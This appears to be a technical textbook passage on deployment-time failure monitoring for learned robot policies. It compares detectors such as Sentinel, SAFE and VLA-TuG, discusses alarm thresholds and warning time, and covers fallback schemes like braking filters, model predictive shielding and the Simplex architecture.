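Many robot arms work directly from camera images and have neither a value function nor a reliable model. A monitor for these arms can use the policy's own behaviour instead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which Agia and his colleagues first published in 2024. Sentinel monitors *diffusion policies*, which generate a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It combines one detector for erratic behaviour with another for behaviour that is steady but makes no progress.

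STAC, the detector for erratic behaviour, relies on the overlap between successive plans. The policy plans a sequence of actions, executes the first few, then plans again, so both plans cover some of the same future moments. Two plans can differ harmlessly, for example if one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. STAC therefore samples many plans each time and measures how much their distribution changes over the overlap. It adds up these changes during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

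STAC needs no examples of failure, but successful runs can only be used to limit the rate of false alarms, not to estimate how many failures the detector will miss. In particular, it can miss a policy that steadily places an object in the wrong spot, because the policy's actions are consistent.

For such cases, Sentinel sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and time limit. The model then classifies the robot's progress as adequate or inadequate. The table shows results for a simulated task with unfamiliar boxes and for a real robot pushing a chair. Times are measured from the start of the episode.

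| Test | Detector | Failures detected | False alarms on successes | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing unfamiliar boxes | STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Closing unfamiliar boxes | Video model | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Closing unfamiliar boxes | Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Pushing a real chair | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Pushing a real chair | Video model | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
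| Pushing a real chair | Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

Most failures in the box test were erratic, which suits STAC. In simulated tests where the policy failed steadily, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Sentinel detected 93%, but its false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. On six real-world tasks, each score alone worked well on only some, while the combination worked well on nearly all.

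The chair test included ten failures and ten successes. Detecting all ten failures shows, with 99% confidence, only that the detection rate is above 63%. Ten successful runs are also too few to calibrate a 5% false-alarm rate. Even if the threshold is the highest of their scores, the next successful run has a one in eleven chance (about 9%) of exceeding it.

### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

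The box test also included three detectors that compare the robot's camera images with those from earlier successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three detectors raised a false alarm on every success because the boxes looked different. An unusual image is therefore a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of failure. Familiar images don't prove safety either, since the policy failed in 9% of runs with familiar boxes, and the gentle driving policy from the background section crashes on an ordinary dry road, 20 m from an ordinary wall.

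The distinction matters most for vision-language-action models, because users will often give them new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both successes and failures, using the policy's *internal features*, the numbers the network computes in turning images into actions. When the policy fails, these features tend to move into the same region even on different tasks, so a small network can learn to recognise that region.

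The tests measured how often a detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, where guessing gives 50%. In one simulator, a detector based on distance from familiar features scored 88% on tasks used in its training and 53% on unseen tasks. The better version of the SAFE detector scored 90% on training tasks and 85% on unseen ones. Its average score over four combinations of policy and simulator fell only from 81% on training tasks to 78% on unseen ones.

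These figures measure how well a detector ranks runs. A robot also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which can fail even if the ranking is good. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting, after calibrating it in ordinary conditions. With a policy called π0, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41. This score is high only if most alarms are correct and most failures trigger one. Adding runs with distractor objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54.

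That is a real gain, but a detector that labelled every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another policy, π0-FAST, the additional data raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. These scores are averages over nine thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might score higher.

### Catching the failure before it happens

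A detector can score well by recognising the aftermath of a failure, such as a cup already lying on the floor. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that SAFE encourages this by labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure during training. Their detector, VLA-TuG, trains only on the part of a failed run before the mistake becomes apparent. They used an AI model to find that moment in each video.

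The main measure is the average share of failures caught in time as the false-alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. An alarm is in time if it comes no later than the mistake. Raising alarms on randomly chosen runs would score at most 20%. The table includes *FailureSpot* (2026), a detector designed to identify the individual moments when a run is failing. LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-X are simulated benchmarks, and π0.5 and GR00T are policies.

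| Test | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE, unseen | FailureSpot, unseen | STAC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 36.4 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 44.7 | 17.5 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 20.4 | 28.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
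| Real arm | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | – | – |

VLA-TuG's advantage over SAFE on LIBERO-X grew as the tasks became less familiar. But on unseen tasks, even the best score in the table means that only about half of the failures were caught in time, averaged over these false-alarm rates. On the real arm, VLA-TuG was only slightly better than chance. STAC's scores are much lower than in Agia's tests partly because those tests counted any alarm during a failed run, however late. (Podolinsky and colleagues ran their own versions of the older detectors, with different policies.)

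Most conformal methods set a threshold that limits only false alarms. For VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that meets two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. If the calibration data can't support both, the method returns no threshold. For most targets, this happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 LIBERO-X test splits.

On seen tasks, the method met both its false-alarm and early-detection targets in every split where it returned a threshold. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of such splits, depending on the target, and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. An ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of splits. This comparison favours the new method, because its percentages exclude the splits in which it returned no threshold.

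The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how often the policy fails. In the LIBERO-X data, 58% of runs failed, and Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee on seen tasks that 58% to 71% of alarms were correct, depending on the target. If a better policy failed in 1% of runs, a detector that caught 80% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 8 failures in 1,000 runs and wrongly flag 99 successes, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. As a policy improves, its monitor needs a much lower false-alarm rate to remain useful.

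### How much warning is enough

A warning is useful only if it comes while the robot's response can still work, and that deadline can be well before the failure. On a wet road, the car needs 18 m to stop from 12 m/s, so a warning 15 m from the wall comes 3 m too late. The car is still 1.25 seconds from the wall at that speed, so a test that counted every alarm before the collision would record a success.

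Any delay in the monitor moves that deadline further from the wall. If the car travels at speed v, can decelerate at a, and takes t seconds to produce and act on a warning, the trouble must be detectable at a distance of at least

v²/(2a) + vt.

In the LIBERO-X tests, VLA-TuG computed a new score every 0.4 seconds. The car would travel 4.8 m while waiting that long for a score, so the sign of trouble would have to appear 22.8 m from the wall. Sentinel's video model took 14 seconds on average to answer, and the car would travel 168 m in that time. That delay may be acceptable for an arm that has stopped making progress, and Agia uses the model only for such failures. He also states that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

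Even VLA-TuG's stricter measure doesn't guarantee enough time to act, because an alarm raised at the same moment as the mistake counts as early. Podolinsky and colleagues show examples in which a pause and a small correction rescued a simulated task and a real one, but they did not measure how often this works.

### Switching, correcting and slowing down

The simplest response is *least-restrictive switching*, which many of the safety filters in earlier sections use. The policy acts freely until the predicted next state is unsafe, and then a safety controller abruptly takes over. Near the boundary, control can switch between the two many times a second, which wears out motors. A designer can prevent this by returning control to the policy only once the robot is well inside the safe region.

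A control barrier function allows a smoother response, such as the gradual increase in minimum braking described in the section on certificates. Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter based on such a function usually has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and that the problem can take too long to solve or have no solution. Measurement noise can also turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, so the filter's corrections start and stop.

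Another option is to blend the two controllers, giving the safe one more weight as the robot nears the boundary. But the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the policy steers left around a post and the safe controller steers right, blending them may send the robot straight into it.

The correction can also cause its own distribution shift. A diffusion policy learns from demonstrations recorded without a filter, so a filter that pushes the arm sideways can take it to positions the policy has never encountered. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing only the arm's speed along its planned path. Before each short stretch of motion, the filter checks that the arm could complete it and then stop without a possible collision. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed. The policy receives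 images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not in itself give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

The braking filter was tested on three simulated tasks with a moving ball in the workspace. Average task success was 69% with the braking filter and 4% with a barrier-function filter, when neither allowed contact with the ball. An unfiltered, unsafe controller succeeded 91% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the arm can stop quickly and that there are limits on how fast nearby objects move and on errors in measuring their positions. Staying on the planned path does not protect the car if it starts braking too late.

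### Model predictive shielding and the Simplex architecture

Both the switch and the braking filter need to know that the fallback will work before they let the policy continue. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks this by simulation while the robot runs:

1. Simulate one step of the learned policy from the present state.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a backup policy for up to a fixed number of steps.
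3. If the backup reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, without entering the failure set on the way, let the learned policy act.
4. Otherwise, use the backup policy now.

For the car, the backup brakes fully, and the states where the car can remain safe indefinitely are those where it has stopped short of the wall. For a walking robot, the backup might have one part that brings the robot to a standstill and another that then keeps it upright. The first part can itself be a learned policy.

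The safety proof works one step at a time. The robot starts in a state where the backup works, and the learned policy may act only if the backup will still work afterwards. The method does not need to compute the whole safe region in advance, and it handles a new obstacle by including it in the next simulation. The proof assumes that the simulation is exact, with known, deterministic dynamics and accurate obstacle positions.

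The *Simplex architecture*, an older design, uses the same kind of switch but usually relies on a region engineers have certified in advance. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simpler verified one, and a module that chooses between them. This choice takes less computation than running a new simulation, but the region covers only the conditions the engineers analysed.

### The fallback has a safe region too

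A change in conditions can shrink the fallback's safe region at the same time as the policy's. In the background section, a filter that assumed a dry road braked too late in the rain, and the car hit the wall. A shield that simulates its backup with the same dry-road model would also fail, even while following its rule correctly at every step, because full braking could no longer prevent the crash past the 18 m mark.

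The gentle policy would make a more dependable backup because rain does not move its boundary, although it would have to take over earlier on dry days. A fallback that uses less than the robot's full abilities can therefore be the safer choice when those abilities may change. Such a fallback doesn't help if the distance sensor is wrong, because it depends on the same reading as the policy.

Jäger and colleagues measured the problem on their physical delivery robot, which must stay within 1 m of its path. The decision module predicts where the main controller will take the robot and hands over control to a fallback if the predicted state is outside the fallback's certified region. Engineers had computed that region with a simple model that left out wheel slip and motor delays. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same model, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the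 robot within 0.98 m of its path.

The real robot drove in circles while the researchers injected faults into the main controller. The table adds up the results for three versions of the fallback on three circle sizes. A violation means the robot strayed more than 1 m from its path.

| Look-ahead | Takeovers by the fallback | Violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
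| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

With the look-ahead that was sufficient in the simple simulation, more than one violation occurred for every two takeovers. Based on a more detailed simulator, 0.5 seconds should have been enough, but on the real robot only 0.75 seconds prevented every violation. All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred with a version that could switch between two fallback controllers, designed to combine the larger certified region of one with the faster recovery of the other. If the 70 takeovers in the last row are representative and independent, fewer than 6.4% of takeovers lead to a violation, with 99% confidence.

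A longer look-ahead acts as a margin, but the right length depends on the conditions. When the car uses a dry-road model at 12 m/s, looking half a second ahead adds 6 m, which is exactly the extra distance it needs to stop on a wet road. At 24 m/s, the stopping distance rises from 48 m on a dry road to 72 m on a wet one, so half a second adds only 12 of the 24 m needed.

In a final test, a neural network trained on human driving controlled the robot on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The fallback took control three times across three runs, for about a second or less each time, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. These figures exclude takeovers caused by breaks in the path at the start and end of the track. The test didn't include a run of the network alone, so it's unclear whether the takeovers prevented any violations. Three runs without a failure are also too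 few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and it could still be as high as 78% at 99% confidence.
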